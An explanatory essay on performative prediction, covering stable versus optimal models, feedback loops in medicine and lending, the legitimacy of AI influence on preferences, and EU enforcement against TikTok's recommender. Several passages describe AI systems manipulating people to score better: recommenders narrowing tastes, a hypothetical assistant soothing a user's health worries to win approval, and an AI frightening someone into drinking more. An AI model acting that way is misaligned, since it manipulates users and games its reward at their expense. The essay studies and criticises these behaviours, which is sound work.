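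Ordinary care can mislead a model in the same way, even if no score has influenced that care. In the mid-1990s, an American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, one system learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than other patients. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that followed the model would have sent these patients home, although their risk without hospital care was much higher than average.

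Testing the model on other patients from the same records could not reveal the mistake, because those patients had received the same care. The researchers noticed it only because this system expressed what it had learned as readable rules. They assumed that their more accurate neural networks had learned the same thing. They could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they didn't know what similar errors remained, so they used a simpler model whose weights they could inspect and change.

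Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate but still readable model on 9,847 of the project's patients and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients too had received earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can delete the model's term for such a condition or reverse it by hand. But someone must first recognise the error, and the edit doesn't reveal how high the risk would be without the extra care.

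### Predicting outcomes under a stated treatment

An ordinary score predicts what will happen to patients under whatever care they usually get. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, make the problem explicit. Let π be the share of a group that gets the treatment, μ₁ the group's survival with treatment and μ₀ its survival without it. If doctors choose at random within the group, then

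observed survival = (1 − π)μ₀ + πμ₁

The score learns this mixture, so it goes out of date when π changes, even if the patients and the treatment stay the same. Mishler and Dalmasso suggest predicting the outcome under a specified decision instead. In medicine this is called prediction under intervention, and it is the same idea as asking an adviser for a separate forecast for each action.

At the cancer centre, such a model would predict 60% survival for the slow group with or without radiotherapy. For the fast group, it would predict 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without. The centre could then treat only the fast group. Deaths would return to 100, as when it treated everyone, but half as many people would suffer the side effects. The predictions would remain correct whichever patients the centre treated, so it would not need to retrain the model after changing its treatment decisions. It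 would still need to update the model if the therapy improved.

The difficulty is getting the data. The centre's old records contain no untreated patients, so they can't show that survival in the fast group would fall to 20%. van Amsterdam and colleagues say that these methods need one of two sources:

- Large, good-quality randomized trials with detailed information about patients before treatment. Random assignment makes the treated and untreated patients comparable.
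- Observational records that include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If doctors withheld treatment from patients who looked frail, and nobody recorded frailty, the model will credit the treatment with the better survival of stronger patients.

The records must also include enough similar patients who received each treatment. One standard method, inverse probability weighting, weights each patient by the inverse of their chance of receiving the treatment they got. If one in five similar patients received ECMO, each of those who did counts five times. If none did, the method can't estimate how such patients would do on ECMO.

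*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests the simpler approach of giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced. This would reduce the feedback, but it would also discard information about the patients whose treatment is most in doubt. Elmer and colleagues warn that leaving out everyone who died after withdrawal makes the remaining patients unrepresentative.

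For cardiac arrest, neither source of data is easy to get. Few people would accept a trial that withdrew life support at random. Some researchers have used records from places where withdrawal is illegal or culturally unacceptable, but doctors there may still give less intensive treatment to patients they expect to die. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that better statistics cannot solve the problem, and recommend that designers look for something else to predict that doctors can observe and would still find useful.

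## When a stable model is safer than the best-scoring one

Neither a stable model nor an optimal one is safer in every case. The cancer centre's retrained score was stable, but 20 more patients died under it than under the old policy. For the lender, the optimal model harmed the weaker group more than the stable one did. How much the choice matters depends first on how far apart the two models are.

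### A limit on the distance

Perdomo and colleagues proved that any stable model and any optimal model satisfy

‖θ_O − θ_S‖ ≤ 2·L_z·ε / γ

As in the conditions for retraining, ε is the most the data can move per unit change in the parameters, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. L_z is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.

The proof compares two effects of moving the parameters a distance d away from the stable model. The move raises the loss on the stable model's own data by at least γd²/2, because the loss curves upward from its lowest point. It also shifts the data by at most εd, which can lower the loss by at most L_z·εd. For the optimal model, the decrease must be at least as large as the increase, so γd²/2 can't be more than L_z·εd, and d can't be more than 2L_zε/γ.

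The stable model and the best-scoring one are therefore close if people react weakly, if the loss curves sharply, or if the loss changes little when the data change. For the loan example, with θ restricted to values that give valid probabilities, the upper limit on the distance between them is 0.25 and the actual distance is 0.067. If the limit is larger than the whole range of models under consideration, it gives no information about how close the two are.

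### The case for optimizing

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a case in which the only stable model is the worst one available. It can be pictured as a video site deciding how much space θ, from 0 to 10, to give a new subject. Viewers have no interest in the subject except what the site creates by showing it, so their interest is z = εθ. The site's loss is

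ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + (γ/2)θ²

The first term is the site's gain from showing people what interests them, and the second is the cost of the space. Let β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75. Retraining treats the interest z as fixed, and the best amount of space is then θ = z. A site that starts with θ = 10 creates an interest of 7.5, so it cuts the space to 7.5. Interest then drops to about 5.6, the site cuts the space again, and both shrink towards zero.

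Putting z = εθ into the loss gives the performative risk:

PR(θ) = (γ/2 − εβ)θ² = −0.25θ²

The site's loss therefore rises from −25 to −14.1 to −7.9 and eventually to 0. Every round of retraining makes the site worse off, and the optimal model was the one it started with.

Retraining converges here when ε is below γ/β, which is 1, and the stable model is optimal when ε is below γ/(2β), which is 0.5. When ε is between 0.5 and 1, retraining converges to the worst model. The distance limit doesn't rule this out, because it allows a distance of 15 and the range is only 10 wide. Widening the range can make the difference in loss arbitrarily large.

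However, a higher loss for the site isn't necessarily worse for viewers. The optimal site creates an interest nobody had and then earns its reward by serving it. Viewers may or may not be glad of that, and the formula doesn't account for whether they are.

In another of the paper's examples, the optimal model achieves a lower loss than the stable one by underestimating the average. A forecaster predicts a quantity that averages 10 whatever the forecast, but whose standard deviation equals the forecast (ε = 1 in the paper's notation). The stable forecast is 10, which is right on average, and its expected loss (half the squared error) is 50. The optimal forecast is 5, with an expected loss of 25. Anyone who had to plan for the average would be better off with the stable forecast.

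A stronger argument for optimizing is that retraining ignores harm. Suppose a lender adds a penalty for a high average default rate to its loss function. The penalty depends on the data, which retraining treats as fixed, so it is the same for every candidate model. Miller and colleagues point out that adding the penalty therefore doesn't change the stable models. A lender that wants its model to lower defaults has to account for how the model affects borrowers.

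Suppose the lender in the loan example adds a penalty of λ times the square of half the gap between the two groups' repayment rates. At λ = 1, the penalty exactly cancels the reward for making outcomes more certain, so the stable model becomes optimal. At λ = 2, the optimal model predicts 58% and 42%, and the groups repay at 62% and 38%, a smaller gap than the stable model produces. Retraining ends at the stable model for any λ.

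Miller and colleagues proposed finding optimal models by first deploying randomly chosen ones to estimate how the data change in response, then calculating the best model from that estimate. If the response is linear, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of parameters. For general trial-and-error search methods, it grows with the square of the number of parameters.

Two simulations tested this. The first used a regression whose outcomes responded to the model. Retraining methods came close to the optimum when the response was weak and made no progress when it was very strong. In the second, loan applicants changed their details to get a better score from a simulated lender. Optimizing gave clearly higher accuracy than retraining, even when the response was very weak. Slow training may explain part of that difference, since the simulations compared algorithms that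 were still learning from samples.

### The case for stability

A stable model fits the people it is used on at least as well as any other model under consideration would. Users of the predictions usually assume this, but an optimal model can violate the assumption by design, as the forecast of 5 does.

If the loss measures only accuracy, the main safety argument for stability is that retraining, like stop-gradient training, doesn't reward a model for making people easier to predict. A stable model may still make them easier to predict, but only as a side effect.

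Aiming for stability is also more practical. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) does so because finding an optimal model takes many deployments and usually a simulator of how people respond. Without a simulator, a company has to try out poor models on real people to learn how they respond, and those people suffer the consequences. A wrong estimate of how people respond can also produce an "optimal" model that is worse than the stable one, as it did for the lender that overestimated ε.

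Engineers also have better tools for finding stable models than optimal ones. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, step-by-step methods are guaranteed to find an optimal model only if the performative risk as a whole is convex, which is a much stronger assumption than convexity of the loss. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* describes methods for finding optimal models as relatively scarce. Farina and Perdomo list it as an open question when a stable model is also optimal.

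### Several stable models, or one that retraining misses

A single stable model is guaranteed only when people react weakly to the model's predictions. When they react more strongly, there may be several stable models, like the bank's three honest forecasts, and which one retraining reaches depends on the starting point.

In dynamical systems theory, an equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) applies this idea to AI systems that people adapt to. Early deployment happens when developers know least about its consequences, but its timing, scale and interface may determine which equilibrium a population reaches. Leaving a bad equilibrium later may be difficult or impossible. Random disturbances can eventually move a population to a more robust equilibrium, but in some models the wait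 grows exponentially with population size.

In an extreme case from Miller and colleagues, every model is stable. The outcome equals the model's prediction on average, but it varies more when the prediction is higher. Retraining would leave any model in place, and an engineer who checked for stability would approve it, even though the optimal model predicts zero.

Retraining can also fail to reach a stable model even when one exists. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with θ between −1 and 1, a loss of βyθ, and an outcome y = εθ, where β and ε are positive. If θ is positive, so is y, and the loss on that outcome is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying that model makes y negative, and the loss is then lowest at θ = 1. Retraining alternates between these two models forever, however weakly the outcome reacts to the model. The model at θ = 0 is both stable and optimal, while the two at −1 and 1 have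 the highest loss once the outcome reacts. Retraining fails to converge because the loss is linear in θ and so has no curvature. Adding a large enough penalty proportional to θ² would provide curvature and make retraining converge to zero.

### Groups that lose out

Even a smooth path to a stable model can be harmful. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, consider a service with two groups of users. Group A makes up 70% and always has an outcome of 1, while group B makes up 30% and always has an outcome of 0. The model makes one prediction θ for everyone, and each group shrinks if its squared loss is higher than the other's. In each round, group A's share p changes by

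0.1 × [θ² − (1 − θ)²] = 0.1 × (2θ − 1)

The best fit is θ = p, so the first model predicts 0.7. This suits group A better than group B, and group A's share rises to 74%. The next model predicts 0.74, which suits group B even less. After about six rounds, group B has gone.

Loss falls from 0.21 to zero as group B disappears. Nobody rewarded the model for driving anyone out, but it ended up with the easiest possible population to predict. The stable model is also optimal here, so switching between stability and optimality as the aim would not have saved group B. If group B had started with 70% of the population, group A would have disappeared instead. An exact 50–50 split would have lasted, but any small deviation would have grown.

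In their other example, both groups stay but one gets worse decisions. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and people at 0.5 or above are qualified. Applicants can raise their scores before a decision, by 0.2θ in group A and 0.01θ in group B, where θ is the cutoff. Group A again makes up 70%. Retraining raises the cutoff until it offsets group A's manipulation, at θ = 0.5 + 0.2θ, or 0.625. Every decision about group A is then correct, but about 12% of group B are qualified and rejected. The model is stable because lowering the cutoff slightly would correct some of these mistakes but cause more than twice as many new ones in group A.

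The usual remedies for unfairness between groups are to penalize the difference in their losses or to give the disadvantaged group more weight in training. Jin and colleagues show that common versions of both can stop retraining from converging. Their alternatives improve fairness and provably preserve stability.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

These results assume that the engineers see everyone's outcome. But a lender learns only whether the applicants it accepts repay their loans. Valdrighi and colleagues proved that retraining on those applicants alone can lead to a model as far from the stable one as the range of models allows.

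The example doesn't need people to react to the model. Every applicant would repay a loan. A tenth of them have a feature x = 1, and the rest have x = −1. The lender estimates the chance of repayment as 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), with θ between 0 and some maximum, say 5, and accepts anyone at 50% or above. If the lender could see everyone's outcomes, the best model in this range would be θ = 0, which gives every applicant a 50% chance, so the lender accepts them all. But if θ starts above zero, the lender accepts only the tenth with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining raises θ to 5. The lender now gives this group a 99.3% chance of repaying and everyone else 0.7%. Because it rejects the other nine-tenths, it never learns that they would have repaid too.

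Valdrighi and colleagues suggest assuming something close to the worst about the missing outcomes. The lender sets lower and upper limits on each rejected applicant's chance of repaying, and trains on a loss at least as high as any chance within those limits would give. If retraining with complete data would converge, this method stays within a fixed distance of the stable model. The distance is smaller when the lender rejects fewer people or knows more about those it rejects. They did not prove that the method converges.

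In a lending simulation based on real credit-score data, the method came closer to the true stable model over 400 rounds than the alternatives did, and almost matched a lender with complete data. To set the limits, the lender needs to know how fast the chance of repayment can change between similar applicants, which can't be learned from accepted applicants alone. In one version, the researchers estimated it from a small number of applicants accepted at random, so even aiming for a stable model, which was supposed to avoid experiments, may require one.

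### Accurate forecasts that are worth little

Perdomo proved in 2025 that a forecaster can learn to make multicalibrated forecasts of events it influences. This standard is stricter than calibration because the forecasts must be right on average within each of many groups as well as overall. The method runs a learning rule that corrects itself after every outcome, keeps every forecasting function the rule produces, and picks one at random for each new case. It takes roughly the same computing time as when nobody reacts to the forecasts.

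For yes-or-no outcomes and squared loss, Perdomo proved that such a forecaster is also stable compared with any set of rival models covered by its accuracy tests. So we should expect stability from a learner that keeps correcting its forecasts against actual outcomes.

But the forecaster that stayed near 50% also passes these tests, to within any margin, however small, even though it had the worst loss possible in its population. Its forecasts explain none of the variation between outcomes. Someone who saw only its record might conclude that the events were hard to predict and that the forecasts had no effect on them. A school with such a forecaster would have accurate numbers that didn't help it decide which pupils to support.

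Data is also harder to learn from when predictions influence the people in it. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on how much worse a model trained on a sample can do on the whole population than the best model for that population. The limits get looser as more people in the sample react to predictions, and collecting a larger sample doesn't tighten them unless the share who react falls.

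In the worst case, a model can be perfectly stable on the sample used to test it and wrong about everyone else. For example, a navigation company might test an app on drivers in San Francisco who behave as it predicts, then release it across the Bay Area to drivers who do the opposite.

German records of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012 illustrate the limits. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them (3%) had changed in at least one recorded feature. If those changes were reactions to a model's predictions, the model's loss on the population could exceed its loss on the sample by up to about 0.3. That is a lot, given that predicting 50% for everyone gives a loss of 0.69 on the same scale. Nearly all of the 0.3 came from the 3% who changed, and only 0.01 from the limited size of the sample. These are worst-case limits, so the actual gap could be far smaller.

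When an employment office gives more people training because of its predictions, it helps more people but can be less sure of its next predictions. Rodemann and colleagues advise using the first model, fitted before anyone reacted, and using the later data to estimate how people react. This advice conflicts with retraining until the model is stable, but it makes sense when a guarantee for new people matters more than the best fit to people already in the sample.

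### Choosing an aim

The choice depends mostly on what the loss measures. A stable model is safer when the loss measures only accuracy, because an optimal model can improve its score by making people more predictable at their own expense. The same applies to clicks and satisfaction ratings, which a system can raise by changing what people click on or approve of. If the loss measures something people want, such as survival, the optimal model is better, since steering people then means helping them. Had the cancer centre optimized for survival, it would have gone back to treating the fast-growing tumours.

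When predictions fulfil themselves, a model can usually improve its accuracy score by exaggerating, which is a reason to prefer a stable model. But a harmful stable model also looks most convincing in this case, so the company should check its effect on people in a trial. The case for stability is stronger when predictions defeat themselves, provided that people react smoothly. A single public forecast then has exactly one stable value, and optimizing the score instead gains less. In the loan example, optimizing gained about an eighth as much when ε was −0.25 as when it was 0.25. If people react abruptly at a cutoff, there may be no stable model, and the choice is between randomizing among several models and optimizing for a loss that measures welfare.

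The stronger the effect, the more the choice between the stable and optimal models matters. If 2L_zε/γ, which bounds the distance between them, is small compared with differences that would matter in practice, retraining is good enough for either purpose and takes much less work. With a strong effect, the models can be far apart. Someone with a good measure of welfare then has more reason to optimize, because the stable model may be the worst available, while someone who can measure only accuracy has more reason not to.

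Stability is a useful aim only if there are few stable models. If there is only one, retraining under the right conditions reaches it from any starting model. Otherwise the company has to choose among them, and should do so by what each model does to people. If it keeps the one with the lowest loss, it is again selecting for people who are easy to predict. The company could check whether there are several stable models by retraining from very different starting models, in a simulation or in separate towns. If there are, it needs a measure of welfare to choose between them, which is a reason to optimize welfare directly if it can estimate each model's effect.

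An outer loop that selects models by their results can undo the benefit of retraining, as it did on the simulated news site. A company that retrains its recommender every night and keeps the version with the best monthly figures is partly optimizing, even if its engineers don't intend to. If the company can measure welfare, it should select on that and accept that it is optimizing. If it can measure only accuracy, it should compare the versions on the same data, from users none of them has served, so that no version scores better because it changed its own audience.

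## Which influence on a population is legitimate

A collision warning system predicts a crash and alerts the driver. Suppose 1,000 dangerous moments would lead to 900 crashes without the alert and 20 with it. The system drastically changes the outcomes it predicts, and people buy it for that reason. A video feed that narrows its viewers' interests from ten subjects to three also changes what it predicts, but few viewers asked for that.

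The alert makes its own forecasts look wrong, as the hospital score did when it helped doctors prevent low blood pressure, while the narrowing makes the feed's forecasts look better. This difference is a reason to examine the feed more closely, but it doesn't settle whether the feed's influence is legitimate. A program that teaches long division also gets better at predicting its pupils' answers as they learn, because pupils who know the method mostly give the same answer, and that is no reason to stop the teaching.

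Five tests are more promising: whether the change serves the system's goal, whether the person would endorse it, whether it would have happened anyway, whether it works through reasons, and whether the person could have refused. Each test gets some cases right but has counterexamples that are hard to explain away.

### Goals, approval and the natural course

One test of whether an influence is legitimate is whether it serves the goal the system's designers gave it. A collision warning passes because it exists to prevent crashes, and the change it causes serves that goal. A recommender that was supposed to find out what people like, but instead changes what they like, fails the test, and Krueger and colleagues objected to it on these grounds. The best argument for the test is that a company can state a goal in advance, and the public can then debate the goal without having to examine every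 effect.

But the goal may be the problem. If a company builds a feed to maximize viewing time, narrowing people's tastes may serve that goal. In Sparr's simulation, the platform owner wanted clicks on extreme posts, and users became extreme. A system that passes the test has done what its owner wanted, but the people it changed may have wanted something else.

Asking people whether an influence on them is legitimate may not settle the question, because their answer can depend on when they give it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. The assistant had not yet had a chance to tamper with her earlier judgement, but her later one draws on more experience, which matters a great deal for some changes. Someone who hated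 piano lessons as a child may be glad of them at thirty, and could hardly have known beforehand what playing would be like.

Approval afterwards is easier to corrupt than approval beforehand. An assistant trained for Alice's future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health instead of nagging her about vegetables, because soothing works better. She would end up eating badly and be sincerely content, though this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help. Approval beforehand can also be mistaken, as with Derek, who longed for a poet's life that would make him miserable.

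Requiring both approvals rules out what happened to Alice and Derek, and it also rules out the piano lessons. Like a standard based on initial preferences, it doesn't protect someone who is already a conspiracy theorist.

One way to judge an influence without asking anyone is to compare the result with what would have happened without the system. The "natural" preferences used earlier to penalize a recommender are based on this idea. The advantage is that a company doesn't have to decide which tastes are good. However, the collision warning fails this test completely, because without it the driver crashes. If the test covers only tastes and beliefs, a good teacher or therapist still fails, since people go to them to leave their natural course. People without a particular feed would also be watching something else, perhaps television or a rival's feed, and nothing makes those influences more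 legitimate.

### Reasons, weaknesses and exits

Another approach is to judge influence by how it works. Giving people reasons they can weigh for themselves is legitimate, but hiding something from them or exploiting a weakness is not. This explains why it is acceptable for a documentary to change someone's politics but not for a lender to publish one credit score and secretly use another. It also lets a critic object to a method without first deciding what people ought to want.

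An influence can be manipulative even if its target notices it. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) disagree with writers who count only unnoticed influence as manipulation. They point out that people can know about a manipulative technique, understand how it works, and still fall for it. For example, a gambler who can explain why near misses on a slot machine are compelling may keep playing.

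The collision warning is an awkward case here too, because a loud alarm startles the driver into braking before they can deliberate, and they are grateful for it. The feed is awkward in the opposite way. Every video in it might be truthful, clearly labelled and on a subject the viewer chose, but fifty videos about loneliness in one evening can still affect the viewer in a way that one doesn't. Anyone who checks the videos one at a time will miss this influence, because it comes from the selection.

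Freedom to refuse or leave is the most modest of the tests because it lets each person judge by their own standards. It also limits how much a firm can change people's behavior, since the firm's performative power depends on their alternatives. But a habit-forming feed can weaken the ability to refuse or leave that this test relies on. For example, a viewer may spend an hour meaning to close an app, even though they are free to close it at any time.

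The test has another gap when the influence is on a population. A depositor who never read the newspaper's forecast still loses money in the bank run, and someone who leaves a social network still lives under the government its users elect. Conversely, doctors may have good reason to act on a prediction about a comatose patient even though they can't ask the patient's permission.

### A model of people whose preferences can change

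In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues turned the question of whose judgement should count into mathematics. The usual model of a decision-making program has a single, fixed reward function. They replaced it with a dynamic reward Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world.
- Θ, the person's possible states of mind. A state of mind θ covers anything that affects their judgements, including preferences, beliefs and moods.
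- A, the actions open to the AI, one of which is usually to do nothing.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads to world state s′ and state of mind θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each state of mind.

R_θ covers steps that happen while the person is in a state of mind other than θ. For instance, a calm person can rate what an assistant should do when they are furious, and may rate it differently once they are furious. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is rated best in every state of mind the person could reach. The designers then have to choose which state of mind's ratings to use.

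Their example of Diana shows what hangs on that choice. She is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or do nothing. After a nudge she is energized, and without one she is tired. Her two selves rate each step as follows:

| | Do nothing | Nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana | 10 | −100 |
| Energized Diana | −100 | 100 |

Over ten steps, constant nudging is worth −1,000 to tired Diana and 1,000 to energized Diana. If we score each step by how she rates it at the time, the first nudge scores −100 and the other nine score 900 together, for a total of 800. Leaving her on the couch scores only 100 on that measure.

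Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives. The table shows what each one favours for Derek, and for Diana when the trainer has at least three steps.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Nudge | Leave alone |
| Final | The person's at the end | Nudge | Push into poetry until the last step |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Leave alone | Push into poetry |
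| Natural | Those they would have had without the AI | Leave alone | Push into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Push into poetry |
| Privileged | Those of a state of mind the designers pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
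| Unambiguous | Everyone the person could become must do at least as well as under inaction | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Using final ratings leaves the AI freest to influence people, because they judge it after it has changed them. It would nudge Diana even if it had only one step. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles the standard way of training chat assistants on human comparisons, because raters judge an answer only after reading it.

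The initial, natural and myopic objectives appear cautious in Diana's case but not in Derek's. Only two objectives avoid influencing either person, and they do so by keeping the AI idle.

Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist, has exactly the same numbers as Diana, so every entry in her column also applies to him. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but no formula that uses only these numbers can give both answers. Carroll and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to identify the right choice from a problem's mathematical structure.

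One could answer that Bob's original objection ought to grow with the length of the influence, until it outweighs the later gains. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his ratings too, and the original and converted Bob would each keep raising their ratings to outweigh the other's. Treating the state of mind as part of the world, with one reward function for everything, either amounts to the real-time objective or leaves the choice as open as before. Carroll and colleagues accept that more information about Diana and Bob would tell the cases apart, but they doubt that designers could collect all of it for a system like a social network, which affects people's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once.

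The unambiguous objective deserves a closer look, since it comes nearest to a test that everyone could accept. Write EU_θ(π) for the total reward that someone in state of mind θ would expect from the AI's way of acting π. The objective allows π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ in Θ

It then discards any option if another allowed option is better for at least one state of mind and no worse for the others. The collision warning would presumably pass, because a driver in any ordinary state of mind would prefer to have it.

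But passing doesn't guarantee that the method is decent. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but always falls one short of his target. The AI can raise his target to three by making him anxious about dehydration. He then drinks two units, and all his possible selves rate this at least as highly as doing nothing. The unambiguous objective therefore favours frightening him, although he feels worse each day than before. Carroll and colleagues find this result hard to assess. Any test that forbids influencing people through fear would rule the method out.

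They describe a trade-off for designers. Restricting an AI to help that is unambiguously good risks that it does almost nothing, while making difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable risks causing influence that isn't. If no action is unambiguously good, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

These are toy problems with two or three states of mind, built to show that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. In many real cases, a person's past and future selves probably agree about most things, so the unambiguous objective would still allow an AI to do a lot.

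### Asking people how they want to change

The model records how much Diana dislikes a nudge, but it has no direct way to record whether she would like to become someone who enjoys exercise. Her answer might differ from Bob's answer about conspiracy theories, which would distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest letting people rate changes from one state of mind to another, as well as the AI's actions.

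Ashton and Franklin argue that any solution to manipulation by recommenders needs this information. They object to methods that trace how a recommender causes a shift in tastes and then penalize the shift or remove the incentive for it. The recommender may well have caused the shift, but some users are pleased with it, and a causal diagram can't show which ones.

People can have several kinds of wish about their own preferences. A meta-preference is a preference about a preference. Someone who enjoys a film and wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure, while someone who hates exercise and is ashamed of hating it has the reverse. A conative preference is about what one will want in future. For example, someone who dislikes mushrooms might want to come to like them, so as not to miss out on dishes that contain them. People with a guilty pleasure don't necessarily want to lose it, so a recommender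 can't infer conative preferences from meta-preferences.

A preference-change preference is a preference about how one's preferences change. People generally welcome changes they bring about themselves by gaining knowledge or experience, and resent changes that somebody else engineers without their permission. This reintroduces the test about reasons, but lets each person decide which methods are acceptable to them.

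Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender should ask for consent before it serves something that will change the user. Film ratings already do a little of this by warning people about a film's content before they watch. A recommender could also tell users what it has inferred about them. If it infers that someone loves 1970s musicals, they could confirm this or tell the system to treat the evenings spent watching them as an anomaly.

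The case rests partly on stability. Drawing on work by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, Ashton and Franklin say that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences. A burger restaurant on the corner may change what someone wants for lunch, but it probably won't change their wish to be healthy. Meta-preferences can still change, for example because of a serious illness.

Even if meta-preferences are more stable, a system may still be able to change them. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could set out to change the meta-preferences, and then change the preferences with what looks like permission. They leave open how easy this would be. Alice's assistant did something similar when it eased her worries about her health, which were her reason for wanting to eat differently.

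If a company trains its recommender by rewarding it for every change that users say they want, the recommender can gain by influencing what they say, just as a chat assistant can gain by influencing its ratings. The company could protect users' answers by collecting them before the recommender has had much contact with each user and preventing it from altering them later. But people's goals can change, so a forty-year-old might get a feed based on what they hoped to become at twenty.

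Consent also requires knowing what a recommendation will do to someone, and the field experiments suggest that platforms rarely know this. It would be more practical for platforms to ask people occasionally which broad changes they want, such as following politics more or less closely, and check later whether the feed has moved them the other way. The answers would still be open to influence, but platforms would at least notice when they were changing people against their stated wishes.

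### The European Union's rules

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, relies mostly on the test about reasons. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the ban in Article 5(1)(a), which applies to an AI system when all of these conditions hold:

- It uses subliminal techniques that people aren't conscious of, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
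- Its objective or its effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to decide in an informed way.
- They take a decision that they would otherwise not have taken.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The third condition is a comparison with what would have happened without the technique. The harm condition is not among the five tests, but it is useful because it keeps the law from covering cases like a collision alarm that prevents harm by startling people into braking.

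The words "or its effect" matter for systems that learn, because they mean a regulator doesn't have to show that anyone set out to distort behaviour. This helps because there is little evidence about what platforms' algorithms learned to optimise. It is less clear whose purpose makes a technique "purposefully" manipulative if the system learned it in training.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission adopted guidelines on it two days later. The guidelines are not binding, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. The law firm Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Whether harm is significant depends on its severity, its cumulative effects, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it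 is reversible.

The guidelines treat personalized recommendations from transparent algorithms as an example of lawful persuasion. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that they also describe AI-personalized advertising as "not inherently manipulative" if the advertiser doesn't use the forbidden techniques or exploit vulnerabilities. A feed that slowly narrows its viewers' interests would therefore be hard to challenge under this ban, because it may involve no deceptive technique and no single decision to point to. The attention to cumulative effects does give a regulator some basis for a challenge.

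The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). The ban on sexual deepfakes, which was added in December to the same article as the manipulation ban, carries a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The first test of enforcement, reported in October, concerned incidents at AI laboratories (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). No case under the manipulation ban appears to have become public so far.

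Enforcement against recommenders has come through the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Part of that law relies on users' freedom to refuse. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders, and Article 38 requires the largest ones to offer a version that isn't based on profiling the user. Articles 34 and 35 go further by requiring the largest platforms to assess how the design of their recommenders contributes to systemic risks, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures in response (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*).

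In February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken these rules. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the app's highly personalized recommender as addictive features. According to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026), the Commission thought that constant new videos could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings false and meritless and promised to fight them. It could be fined up to 6% of its parent company's global turnover.

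TikTok gave people ways to limit their use, so it formally passed the refuse-or-leave test. The Commission examined whether those tools worked and found the time limits too easy to dismiss and the parental controls too demanding of parents' time and skills, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*. It wants TikTok to disable features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender. In July it reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram, again naming personalized recommendations among the addictive features, as MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports.

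A second finding against TikTok's recommender, on 6 November, comes closest to the narrowing feed. The more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok shows them. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* says that such "rabbit holes" can damage people's mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission is judging the sequence of videos, since the harm can build up even if every video complies with TikTok's rules.

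Isola examined how TikTok assessed this risk in its own 2025 report. The company uses "dispersion" models to avoid showing a run of similar videos on sensitive themes, but doesn't say how much repetition it tolerates. It rated the remaining risk as medium, partly based on how many rule-breaking videos about self-harm and dangerous challenges it had removed. Those figures don't measure whether a user still gets a fifth permitted video on the same theme. Isola argues that the right measure is how often, and for how long, people get recommendations that are harmful because they are repetitive.

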